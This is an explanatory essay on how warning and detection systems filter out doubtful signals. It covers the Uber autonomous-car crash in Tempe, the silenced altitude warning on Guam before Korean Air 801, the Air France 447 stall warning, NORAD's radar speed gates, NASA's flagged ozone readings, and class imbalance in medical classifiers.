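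**The system stopped using an object's previous positions whenever its label changed**, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier technical document from the investigation. Neither document gives Uber's reason. One possible justification is that a new label may mean the sensors have picked up a different object, in which case the old positions would mislead. But a person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, so a changing label is also a sign of an unusual object that needs watching.

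Under Bayes' rule, several seconds of movement towards the car's lane should have added up to strong evidence, but each reset discarded the evidence so far and returned the system to its prior.

A rough calculation shows that Herzberg's position history would have been enough to predict the collision 3.9 seconds before impact. She was about 3 metres from the median at 5.6 seconds before impact and about 6 metres from it at 3.9 seconds, when she entered the left through lane. A straight line through those two positions, at the same pace, would have put her roughly 13 metres from the median at impact, inside the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 metres. At 3.9 seconds the car was 74 metres away, and it needed only about 42 metres to stop, even within the system's own braking limits.

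Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the system had kept a label just long enough to have some history, and it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal it assigned to a vehicle or a bicycle evidently outweighed a brief record of sideways movement.

These assumptions hid her movement. When the system labeled her "other", it assumed she was standing still. When it labeled her a vehicle or bicycle, it assumed she was standing still just after each change of label and then traveling along the adjacent lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the system always predicted that she would stay out of the car's path, so no change of label made the car slow down.

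The car could have slowed because of the uncertainty alone. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) argues that, with no other cars on the road, slowing down to resolve the uncertainty would probably have been safe. A small reduction in speed might have been enough. According to police calculations that Macrae cites, Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (64 centimetres) to clear the car, which would have taken less than half a second at her earlier pace. Driving about 4 mph slower for the last 3.9 seconds would have given her that time.

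### When the system would brake

Uber's system defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system withheld braking for one second, which was called "action suppression". During that second, the system could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over.

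Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Macrae cites press reports that frequent braking and swerving had given one operator a mild concussion in late 2017. The same reports linked the limits on emergency braking to a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, so comfort may have been a motive as well as safety.

Action suppression is a hard filter that delays a response. A one-second delay matters little when a hazard is ten seconds away, but this filter applied only when the car already needed to brake hard. At 43 mph, a car covers about 19 metres in a second. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began, so it travelled most of the remaining distance during the delay.

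The system also would not brake hard just to lessen an impact. If the emergency persisted after one second, it checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began slowing gradually. A designer who expects the operator to handle real emergencies might accept this, since braking hard for a false alarm is also risky and can cause a rear-end collision.

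The combination is much harder to defend. An emergency was, by definition, a situation the system could not resolve within its braking limits. After another second at nearly the same speed, the car would be closer to a real obstacle and even less able to avoid it. The system would therefore brake hard only if the danger had eased in the meantime, for example because the obstacle had moved, and it left any danger that persisted to the operator.

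Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the crash. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under its existing limits, it would probably have hit Herzberg at around 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. Much of that remaining speed is due to the limit on how quickly braking could build up. With the limit Uber later adopted, 20 metres per second cubed, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. These are rough estimates that ignore any mechanical delay in the brakes, but they show that the delay and the braking limits have to be assessed together.

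### The missing backstops

Uber relied on the operator to catch what the system missed. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the collision and looked up about one second before it. She did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the collision.

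The system gave the operator no alert when suppression began, even though the delay was partly meant to let her take over. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car about five months before the crash, and it rarely reviewed video from the cameras facing its operators.

Many uneventful trips made it look safer than it was to rely on an operator to back up the automated system. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, which is weak evidence about such a rare danger, and the operator had completed it 73 times in autonomous mode. People are poor at watching for events that almost never happen, so operators tend to become less reliable monitors when the automation rarely fails.

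Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking could have been another safeguard, but Uber's system disabled them whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brakes could not prioritise commands from two systems.

Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done in 20 variations of the crash, changing Herzberg's walking speed and the angle at which she crossed. The simulated driver did nothing. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. In 17 of the variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

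The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so 17 out of 20 is not an estimate of how often the system would succeed on a real road. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph when braking would have begun, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian braking was meant to work. But a physical test gives the result some support. Thatcham Research, a British research centre, sent a dummy pushing a bicycle across a test track in front of the same model of Volvo travelling at the speed of the Tempe crash. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

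Volvo's simulated braking began only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. The main difference at that point was that Volvo's system would have braked immediately, even if braking could only reduce the force of the impact.

### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with changes that addressed each of these assumptions. The system could now assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing in the middle of a block, and it kept an object's previous positions when the label changed. Uber removed action suppression and allowed hard braking to lessen an impact. It moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority, so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on. It put two operators in each car again and added a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several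 seconds.

Uber tested a shorter suppression delay before removing the delay altogether. The company reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this result does not show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph in Tempe.

Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began braking more than four seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

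This is encouraging, but Uber ran the replay itself on a case it already knew, and the software contained other changes too. Because the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian early, the replay is also weak evidence of how the software would handle an object whose label kept changing. Testing each change separately on the same data would have shown which ones mattered.

### The probable cause

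The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and check what the car was doing, because she kept looking at her phone during the trip. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate ways to address automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. It traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

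In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green objects to this weighting. He points out that the report explains at length why people cannot stay vigilant while watching reliable automation. He argues that Uber had far more time and knowledge with which to prevent the crash, and suspects that "probable cause" in practice means the event closest in time to the collision. He also criticises the list of contributing factors for omitting the driving system's faults, including the one-second delay.

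Good evidence supports the NTSB's view that an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The agency estimated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. In a re-enactment under the same lighting, a police officer saw a stand-in from 194 metres away, although the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. Green doubts that every normal driver would have avoided the collision. In any case, watching television at the wheel broke Uber's rules and was much more than a momentary lapse.

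But her failure explains only why the last safeguard did not work. If she had been more attentive, the system would still have had the same blind spots on the next trip. Accordingly, in all its recommendations the NTSB asked Uber, regulators or state officials to change how companies manage the risks of testing. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) notes, however, that prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and that the company settled a civil case with Herzberg's family.

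### Tests that would have exposed the assumptions

Uber could have tested each assumption before the crash, either on a closed track or with recordings from its own cars.

| Assumption | Test | Sign of a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians cross only at crosswalks | Move a dummy across the road at a crosswalk, then repeat the same movement in the middle of a block | The system predicts the second crossing later or not at all |
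| "Other" objects stay still | Compare the predicted positions of "other" objects in recorded drives with where they were two seconds later | Some moved into the car's path |
| A new label makes old positions irrelevant | Replay a recorded crossing while artificially changing the label | The predicted path changes although the movement does not |
| Waiting one second is safe | Run emergency braking in shadow mode, identify the real hazards, and replay them with and without the delay | The delay causes collisions or makes them faster |
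| Hard braking is pointless if a collision is unavoidable | Move a soft dummy into the lane too late for the car to stop | The car hits it at almost full speed |
| The operator will take over | Present an unexpected dummy on a closed track after a long, uneventful drive | The operator responds too late |

Uber already used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and could have used them to test the software too. But according to Macrae, new software could reach public roads without passing a defined set of track tests, and simulation was reportedly not a central part of the programme.

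Software can also check recordings for unstable labels. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) sets out a formal language for such checks. One example rule requires an object to keep its label once it has one, and flags a recording in which a cyclist becomes a pedestrian. Another requires an unknown object to receive a lasting label within a second. Running rules like these on Uber's recordings could have identified other objects whose history the system kept erasing.

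Separate tests could still have missed the combination that killed Herzberg. If the system had consistently labelled a walking dummy as a pedestrian, it could have predicted the crossing from the dummy's speed and passed the test. The track tests therefore also needed a dummy pushing a bicycle across the middle of a block at night, with the complete driving system running and no help from the operator.

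## Warnings and readings suppressed in aviation, air defence and ozone monitoring

Engineers built hard filters into warning systems long before companies tried to sell self-driving cars. Air traffic control, airliners, air defence radar and satellites have all used simple rules, without machine learning, to silence or set aside doubtful signals. How people later handled these rules often mattered as much as the rules themselves. On the Pacific island of Guam, for example, staff silenced a warning as a temporary measure and it stayed off for two and a half years.

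### The altitude warning on Guam

The minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) is software that alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft is below a safe height or soon will be. It compares the altitude sent by the aircraft's transponder with a stored map of the terrain. To alert controllers, it marks the radar display and usually sounds an alarm, so that they can warn the pilots by radio.

The NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000) traces the warning system to the crash of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 near Miami in December 1972. Before the crash, the controller handling the flight noticed that the radar display showed it at 900 feet. The reading was correct, but the equipment was known to show wrong information for up to three radar scans, and the crew gave a reassuring answer when asked about their progress, so the controller saw no immediate danger. The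 FAA, the US aviation regulator, which also runs air traffic control, began installing the warning system in 1977.

Guam received the warning system in 1990. It covered a radius of 55 nautical miles (102 km) around the airport radar and produced many nuisance alarms. In March 1993, staff prepared new settings that limited it to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles from the radar. The ring covered less than 4% of the original area, and no part of it was near the airport.

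According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), local staff, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre reportedly agreed to use these settings only until they found a better solution. No record of the agreement exists. FAA rules allowed facilities to switch the warning off temporarily, but called for a brief written report. When the NTSB asked for documents, the FAA could not give the specific reasons for the change.

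| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 1993 | Staff prepare the settings |
| January 1994 | The FAA delivers the modified software to Guam |
| February 1995 | The settings take effect |
| July 1995 | An FAA evaluation notes that the warning is inhibited |
| April 1996 | A new software version takes effect with the same settings |
| April 1997 | A second evaluation does not mention the problem |
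| 6 August 1997 | Korean Air flight 801 crashes |
| 23 August 1997 | The FAA restores the warning |

The 1996 software version shows how a temporary filter can become permanent. The ring was already part of the site's data, so it went into the new version with everything else, and no one had to decide to keep it. With an expiry date, the ring would have lapsed unless someone had made a case for renewing it.

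The FAA had several chances to notice the problem. Its evaluators found it in July 1995 but listed it as "informational", which required no follow-up, because the agency had no established policy on operating the warning. Their report also mentioned a notice to pilots that investigators could not find.

In the same month, the FAA examined Guam as part of a national review of MSAW settings at 190 facilities, which the NTSB had requested after a Learjet crashed near Dulles airport in 1994. The FAA later reported that it had verified the alignment of the boxes that the software draws around each runway's approach, but a correctly aligned box may still produce no warnings.

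The danger of switching off warnings in certain areas was already well known. In 1989, a USAir jet approaching Kansas City struck four transmission cables in an area where the FAA had switched off the warning to reduce false alerts. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible, and the FAA issued guidance. The NTSB closed the recommendation as acceptably answered in January 1994, the same month the FAA delivered the new software to Guam.

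### The crash of Korean Air 801

Korean Air 801, a Boeing 747 from Seoul, approached Guam through rain showers at about 1:40 a.m. with 254 people on board. The glideslope, a radio beam that guides pilots down to the runway, was out of service, so the crew had to descend in steps, checking their altitude against their distance from a radio beacon. The captain became confused about whether the glideslope was working and descended below the minimum altitude for two of the steps. The aircraft hit Nimitz Hill, about three miles south-west of the airport, and 228 people died.

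The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly, and the failure of the first officer and flight engineer to monitor him effectively. The first officer did call for the crew to abandon the landing, but the captain did not react properly. The NTSB cited the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training as contributing to the crew's failures, and listed the FAA's silencing of the warning and poor management of the system as the last contributing factor.

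That order is reasonable. The crew had the charts they needed and had been told that the glideslope was unusable, while the altitude warning was only a backup for errors like theirs. But the warning could well have worked. When FAA technicians reran the flight with the original settings, the software raised an alert as the aircraft descended through 1,700 feet, 64 seconds before impact.

The NTSB concluded that this would have been enough time to prevent the crash. The approach controller had already transferred the flight to the airport tower, so he would have had to call the tower controller, who would then have had to radio the pilots in time for them to climb. He was also on the line to a controller in Oakland when the alarm would have sounded, but that call lasted about eight more seconds, which would have left almost a minute.

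It is less certain that he would have believed the alarm. In October 1996, the same kind of software generated four alerts for a small aircraft approaching an airfield in Maryland. The aircraft then crashed, killing three people. Neither controller handling it remembered seeing or hearing an alert. An NTSB investigator later found the only MSAW speaker in their radar room covered with heavy paper, held on with what looked like masking tape. If the FAA had left Guam's warning on, with all its nuisance alarms, the controllers there might also have found a way to ignore it.

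Guam had a second altitude warning, which the ring did not affect. It belonged to the long-range radar, made no sound, and used one minimum altitude for the whole final approach instead of a sloping path. It appeared about six seconds before the crash, far too late to help, and stayed on for at least 23 seconds afterwards.

### What the audit found

Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA restored the original warning with settings adjusted to reduce false alerts. Controllers still received about 18 nuisance alarms a day, or one every 80 minutes. At that rate, the ring would have spared them roughly 16,000 alarms between February 1995 and the crash. The original settings would presumably have produced more, but the quick restoration shows that the FAA could have limited false alarms without suppressing nearly all warnings.

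According to the NTSB's chronology, the FAA also recertified the warning at all 193 sites nationwide that had it, and found that no one had adapted the settings at Fayetteville, North Carolina, to a new radar. In its later report, the NTSB counted 192 systems in service and one more, at Aspen, Colorado, that was out of service because the mountains set off so many false alerts. The FAA had told pilots about the Aspen outage.

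Inspectors then flew FAA aircraft at 23 of the sites to see whether the warning responded, an early use of seeded tests. At Florence, South Carolina, they found a silenced area that no one had known about and that recertification had not revealed. If those 23 sites were typical, about eight of the 193 would have had a similar silenced area, although one case is too few for a firm estimate. Until then, the FAA had not required a ground or flight test of the warning when it commissioned a new radar.

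A closer look at ten representative sites also found that staff at three facilities had entered altitudes as heights above the ground, while the software expected heights above sea level. At an airport 600 feet above sea level, for example, a limit meant to be 500 feet above the ground would end up 100 feet below the runway. At two of the three facilities, the limits were hundreds of feet too low, so staff had unintentionally weakened their own warning. According to the NTSB report, the controllers interviewed gave different answers about who was allowed to change the settings.

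The FAA responded by adding the warning to its inspections of new radars, planning periodic flight checks and bringing software changes under central control. In late September 1999, an FAA representative said that Guam's tower was now receiving audible altitude alerts, but about two weeks later another official confirmed that it was not. The equipment was in place, but the alarm sounded only for the facility responsible for the aircraft's label on the radar screen, and the approach controllers never transferred that responsibility to the tower. A test alert with someone listening in the tower would have shown that the alarm wasn't sounding there.

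### The stall warning on Air France 447

The filter on Guam covered an area and stayed in place for years, while the one on Air France flight 447 switched on and off automatically within seconds, depending on how the aircraft was flying.

The flight, an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. It had stalled. Its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was too steep to produce enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose. When the angle of attack exceeds a limit, the A330's stall warning sounds, with a synthetic voice repeating the word "stall".

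The sensors that measure this angle need a steady flow of air. The French air accident investigators' *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) explains that the aircraft's computers therefore treated the angle as invalid if all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots (111 km/h). The stall warning could not sound without a valid angle. The rule was meant to prevent false warnings, and it usually does no harm, because an airliner moving that slowly is almost always on the ground.

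Ice crystals blocked the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying pulled the nose up and the aircraft climbed. The stall warning sounded twice, very briefly. The BEA calculated that it should have lasted longer. The software used airspeed to set the angle at which the warning sounded, and false low speeds raised that angle to about 10 degrees, which probably cut the warning off. The crew may have taken the two brief warnings for a malfunction.

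About 40 seconds later the warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, came back to the cockpit about three seconds before the warning stopped.

The stall warning stopped because the stall had become so deep. The BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447 on 1st June 2009* (2011) puts the angle of attack at more than 40 degrees by then, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The ice had cleared, but air was now reaching the pitot tubes from well below, so they measured much less than the true speed. The last recorded values, a descent of 10,912 feet a minute and a ground speed of 107 knots, imply that the aircraft was moving at about 150 knots, ignoring wind, so it could be moving fast even when the measured speed was below 60 knots.

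The rule could therefore reverse the meaning of the warning:

1. With the nose held high, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle of attack, and the cockpit went quiet.
2. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose and the computers accepted the angle again.
3. The angle was still above 35 degrees, far beyond the limit, so the warning sounded.

Lowering the nose, which was the right response, could thus set off the stall warning, and pulling back again could silence it. Nose-down inputs brought the warning back at least once. Soon after 2:12, according to the BEA, the pilot flying made nose-down inputs, the speeds became valid and the warning sounded again.

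The evidence that the reversed warning taught the crew to keep the nose up is weak. The warning came back ten times during the descent, and the BEA linked two of those returns to nose-up inputs, so the pilots could not easily have learned a pattern from it. They had also failed to respond to 54 seconds of correct warning before the rule took effect. In similar incidents on other flights, many crews had thought the stall warning inconsistent with the situation, and the BEA found that pilots had too little training in stalls at high altitude. The BEA judged that by about 2:12 only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered.

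The rule probably did the most harm by confusing the captain, who had not seen the stall develop. The pilots told him only that they had lost control and did not understand why. The BEA concluded that the warning's repeated starts and stops "certainly contributed" to his confusion. The cockpit had no angle-of-attack display, so he had no other direct way to check that angle.

The BEA recommended that EASA, the European regulator, require a review of how the stall warning works in flight when measured speeds are very low. It also asked EASA and the FAA to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display, and asked EASA to decide when a visual stall warning should accompany the audible one.

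On the A330, a silent stall warning could mean either that the aircraft was not stalled or that the computers could not determine whether it was. A review would have to separate the two. The old rule of silencing the warning when readings are invalid makes sense on the runway. In the air, the computers could continue an existing warning until a valid reading shows that the stall is over, or tell the crew that the warning is unavailable. Continuing it would cause some false warnings if the sensors really had failed, but silencing it is dangerous when the last valid reading showed a deep stall.

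### Speed filters in air defence radar

Removing a filter also has drawbacks, as the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) discovered in February 2023. NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command, watches for attacks by air. Its radars were set mainly to detect bombers and missiles, which are fast, and they screened out many slow objects.

General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, said in a press briefing that operators set "velocity gates", which remove radar echoes outside a chosen range of speeds (Department of Defense, *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, 2023). If the radars showed everything at speeds from zero to about 100 (he gave no unit), he said, operators would see a lot more information. Much of it would be clutter. NORAD had sent fighters after unexplained radar tracks for years, and some of those tracks may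 have been birds or weather. Car radars discount stationary echoes for a similar reason.

A balloon drifts at the speed of the wind, so a gate that removes slow clutter can remove a balloon too. In late January 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon about 200 feet (60 metres) tall crossed Alaska, western Canada and the United States. *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America* (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025) reports that another US military command had alerted NORAD before the balloon reached Alaska, so the crossing does not prove that the gates had failed. After a fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina on 4 February, VanHerck's staff adjusted some of the gates to pick up smaller, slower objects.

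They soon found some, and fighters shot down one over Alaska on 10 February, another over Yukon on 11 February and a third over Lake Huron on 12 February. Counting the balloon, fighters had shot down four objects in US and Canadian airspace in eight days. VanHerck believed that NORAD had never before used force against an object in US airspace.

Melissa Dalton, an assistant secretary of defense, told the Department of Defense briefing that closer scrutiny and enhanced radar might at least partly explain the sudden increase in objects detected, and that companies and researchers fly objects at those altitudes for legitimate purposes. On 16 February, President Biden said intelligence agencies thought the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to private companies, hobbyists or research institutions.

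The gates had been filtering out many harmless objects as well as the occasional dangerous one. When NORAD loosened them, it could detect more objects but had no quick way to tell which were dangerous. VanHerck said that the objects were very small and that pilots flew past too fast to describe them reliably. On 11 February, F-15s sent to investigate a track over Montana found nothing before dark.

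Officials did have reasons to act. They considered the three objects a possible hazard to airliners and noted that their paths came close to sensitive military sites, although they saw no direct military threat. Shooting down one unidentified balloon can be a reasonable precaution, but routinely shooting down everything the wider gates let through would be expensive and sometimes risky. Anyone who loosens a filter therefore needs a plan, before the first alarm, for the harmless cases that will come with the dangerous ones. NORAD could, for example, have spent a few weeks recording slow objects to learn how common they were, although waiting would have been hard to justify just after a foreign balloon had crossed the continent.

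Dalton also hoped the recovered debris would help analysts review earlier tracks they might have overlooked. That review can find an object only if its radar echoes were saved.

### NASA's flagged ozone readings

NASA's ozone measurements show the value of keeping doubtful data. From late 1978, an instrument on the agency's Nimbus 7 satellite mapped the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, and 100 units would form a layer one millimetre thick at 0 °C and sea-level pressure.

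NASA's processing software flagged any ozone reading below 180 Dobson units as doubtful. This was sensible at the time, because no one had reliably reported values that low, and a faulty instrument was much more likely than a sudden collapse of the ozone layer.

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen from around 300 units to around 200. They had used a ground instrument, and many people wondered how a satellite that passed over Antarctica every day could have missed the drop. Many soon accepted the explanation that NASA's software had been programmed to throw the low readings away.

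That explanation is wrong, because the software flagged the readings but kept them. Richard McPeters, a NASA scientist who worked on the data, later recalled that in 1984 his team noticed a sudden increase in low values for October 1983. The team decided that the values were real and submitted a paper to a conference, but the British team published first. Because NASA still had the original readings, it could then show that the loss extended over most of Antarctica, which a single ground station could not have shown.

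The popular story is right that the filter did harm. A flag marks a reading as probably wrong, so analysts have less reason to look at it promptly, and the low values from October 1983 were not explained until the following year. But NASA could recover from the delay because the software had kept the readings. If it had deleted everything below 180 units, the maps would have had gaps where the hole was deepest, and NASA would have had to wait for new measurements to fill them.

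Keeping the readings also lets analysts study them as a group. A single value of 170 units could easily be an error, but hundreds from the same region in the same month are much harder to explain as errors, because random faults would be scattered across the globe. A fault that occurred only in Antarctic conditions could still produce such a cluster, so the satellite readings needed an independent check, which the measurements from Halley Bay provided.

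The same approach would have taken little effort on Guam. The software could have kept the alarm silent inside 54 nautical miles while logging every alert it suppressed, and a supervisor could have reviewed the log each week. The reviews would have shown how many alerts were false and whether better settings could remove the false ones. The log would not have saved Korean Air 801, because nobody would have read it in the 64 seconds before the aircraft hit the hillside.

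How useful a flag is depends on how much time people have to act on it. NASA had months to work out whether its readings were real. The crew of Air France 447 had 2 minutes 43 seconds between the end of the continuous stall warning and the impact, so a flag in a maintenance file would have been useless to them. When a danger develops that quickly, the people who have to act need to see immediately that the system has set a reading aside and what the reading was.

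## Class imbalance in medical classifiers

A medical classifier usually learns what to dismiss from the records of past patients, whereas the silenced zone on Guam and the speed gates at NORAD were rules that someone wrote down and could later remove. Most past patients did not have the disease in question, so the training data contain far fewer dangerous cases than harmless ones, which is called class imbalance.

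Class imbalance lowers every patient's score, leaves the model with few examples of the disease, and can hide a dangerous subgroup within a broad label. The standard remedies mostly correct the low scores, which are the easiest of the three problems to fix.

### How the base rate enters the score

Most classifiers output a probability. Taking logarithms turns Bayes' rule into an addition:

log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds.

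A model that predicts probabilities well has to learn both the strength of the evidence and the prior odds of disease from its training data. If one patient in 1,000 has a disease, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and their natural logarithm is about −6.9. The evidence must therefore favour disease by more than 999 to 1 for the predicted probability to cross a 50% threshold.

Suppose a disease affects 1 in 1,000 patients, and a scan shows a pattern that is 200 times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. This is strong evidence, but the posterior odds are 200 to 999, a probability of about 17%. A system that acts at 50% would send the patient home. The probability is correct, but the threshold is too high. Under Elkan's cost rule, the threshold would be 1% if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

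The learned base rate also causes errors when a model moves to a setting where the disease is more or less common. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) recovers the likelihood ratio by dividing the model's posterior odds by the prior odds in its training data. For the scan above, this gives the original ratio of 200. In a specialist clinic where one patient in 20 has the disease, the same scan means odds of 200 to 19, or a probability of 91%. An uncorrected model would still give 17%. The correction works only if the disease looks the same in both places.

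### Learning from few examples

A model with thousands of features can often separate a handful of ill patients from the healthy ones by accidental details, such as a mark on a film. It then performs perfectly on its training data but poorly on new patients. This overfitting harms the rare class more than the common one.

In *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) explain why classifiers that draw a flat boundary between two clouds of points miss more rare cases in new data. One of their simulations had 10,000 examples, 15% of them rare, with 4,000 features each. The boundary separated the training data perfectly, but only by using chance patterns to push difficult examples, including more than half of the rare ones, onto the correct side. Those patterns carry no information in new data, so rare cases lie closer to the boundary and more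 of them fall on the wrong side. In other simulations, the miss rate climbed towards 100% as the rare class shrank, while the false-alarm rate fell towards zero.

The number of rare examples can matter more than their share of the data. A disease that affects 1% of a million patients still provides 10,000 examples. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), which tested models that sort cells into types, compared two datasets with similar imbalance. The best training method designed for rare classes improved the average score by 9.9% on the dataset with fewer rare examples and by 0.9% on the other. Across 19 rare cell types, those with the fewest examples tended to gain the most. The analysis left out four types that no method could identify reliably, so the pattern does not cover the hardest cases.

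### Subgroups hidden by a label

A label such as "lung cancer" covers several diseases that look different on a scan. Suppose a test set contains 100 ill patients, 80 of whom have some easily recognised cue.

| | Ill patients | Caught | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 80 | 76 | 4 | 95% |
| Without the cue | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 84 | 16 | 84% |

The model's overall sensitivity is 84%, but the fifth of patients who lack the cue account for three quarters of the misses. In a clinic where nobody has the cue, it would catch only 40% of cases.

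This problem is called hidden stratification. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. One of its tasks was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then recorded whether each pneumothorax image in the test set showed a drain.

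About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the study had already been treated with a chest drain. The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and 0.77 on cases without one. The network therefore did worse on untreated pneumothorax, which can kill, than on treated pneumothorax, which is usually benign.

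Later work supports the idea that the drain itself raised the score. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found in two datasets that models were more confident of pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the condition. The original labels did not include drains, so breaking the results down by age or sex would not have exposed the problem. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about image properties that never enter clinical records. Automated searches for subgroups where a model performs poorly are meant to find such hidden failures.

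Poor performance on a subgroup can also go unnoticed because the subgroup is rare, even without any misleading cue. In a separate test on 643 hip fractures, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an overall sensitivity of 98.1%, but only 91.1% for cervical fractures, which made up 13% of the total. By those figures, about seven of the 12 missed fractures were cervical. Sensitivity was lowest, at 90%, for fractures that were subtle on the image.

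A classifier can also perform poorly on a common subgroup. In a third dataset, of limb X-rays marked normal or abnormal, the network had an AUC of 0.98 on images with metal hardware, which made up 11% of the abnormal group, but only 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. The signs of joint disease are subtle, and only 60% of those cases had originally been labeled abnormal, so more data labeled the same way would have repeated the errors.

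*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models that interpret images and text together can also fail badly on particular diagnoses despite good average accuracy. Because the labels in the public X-ray collection came from written reports, and some positive images were taken after treatment, the study repeated its main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

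### What the standard remedies change

Engineers usually respond to a rare class by changing the training data, the training penalty, the score or the threshold.

| Remedy | What engineers do | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling | Repeat rare examples or create artificial ones | The data contain no new patients |
| Undersampling | Discard common examples | The model has less to learn from |
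| Class weighting | Penalise errors on rare examples more heavily | The rare examples are still few |
| Logit adjustment | Subtract a term for each class's frequency from its score | With two classes, the ranking of patients stays the same |
| Moving the threshold | Act at a lower probability | The ranking of patients stays the same |

All five counteract the base rate in the score, and in simple cases they are interchangeable. Giving each ill patient a weight of 999 multiplies a well-fitted model's predicted odds of disease by 999. Using a threshold of 50% on that model's scores is then the same as using a threshold of 0.1% on the original scores. The patient from the earlier example, whose real chance of disease is 17%, gets a score of 99.5%. The decision may be right, but a doctor who reads the score as a probability will greatly overestimate the patient's risk.

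Logit adjustment makes the correction after training. A logit is a class's raw score before the model converts it into a probability. The method replaces the score of class i with

score_i − τ × log N_i,

where N_i is the number of training examples in the class and τ sets the strength of the adjustment. With two classes and τ equal to 1, this cancels the −6.9 and again amounts to a threshold of 0.1%. It is more useful when a model must choose among many diseases, because one threshold cannot correct for all their frequencies.

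The remedies stop being interchangeable in very large models. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, explain that a model large enough to fit every training example perfectly has no training errors left for the weights to act on, so reweighting and resampling change the result very little. Logit adjustment after training still works, and in their analysis it did better than a rival method when the rare classes were no more distinctive than the common ones.

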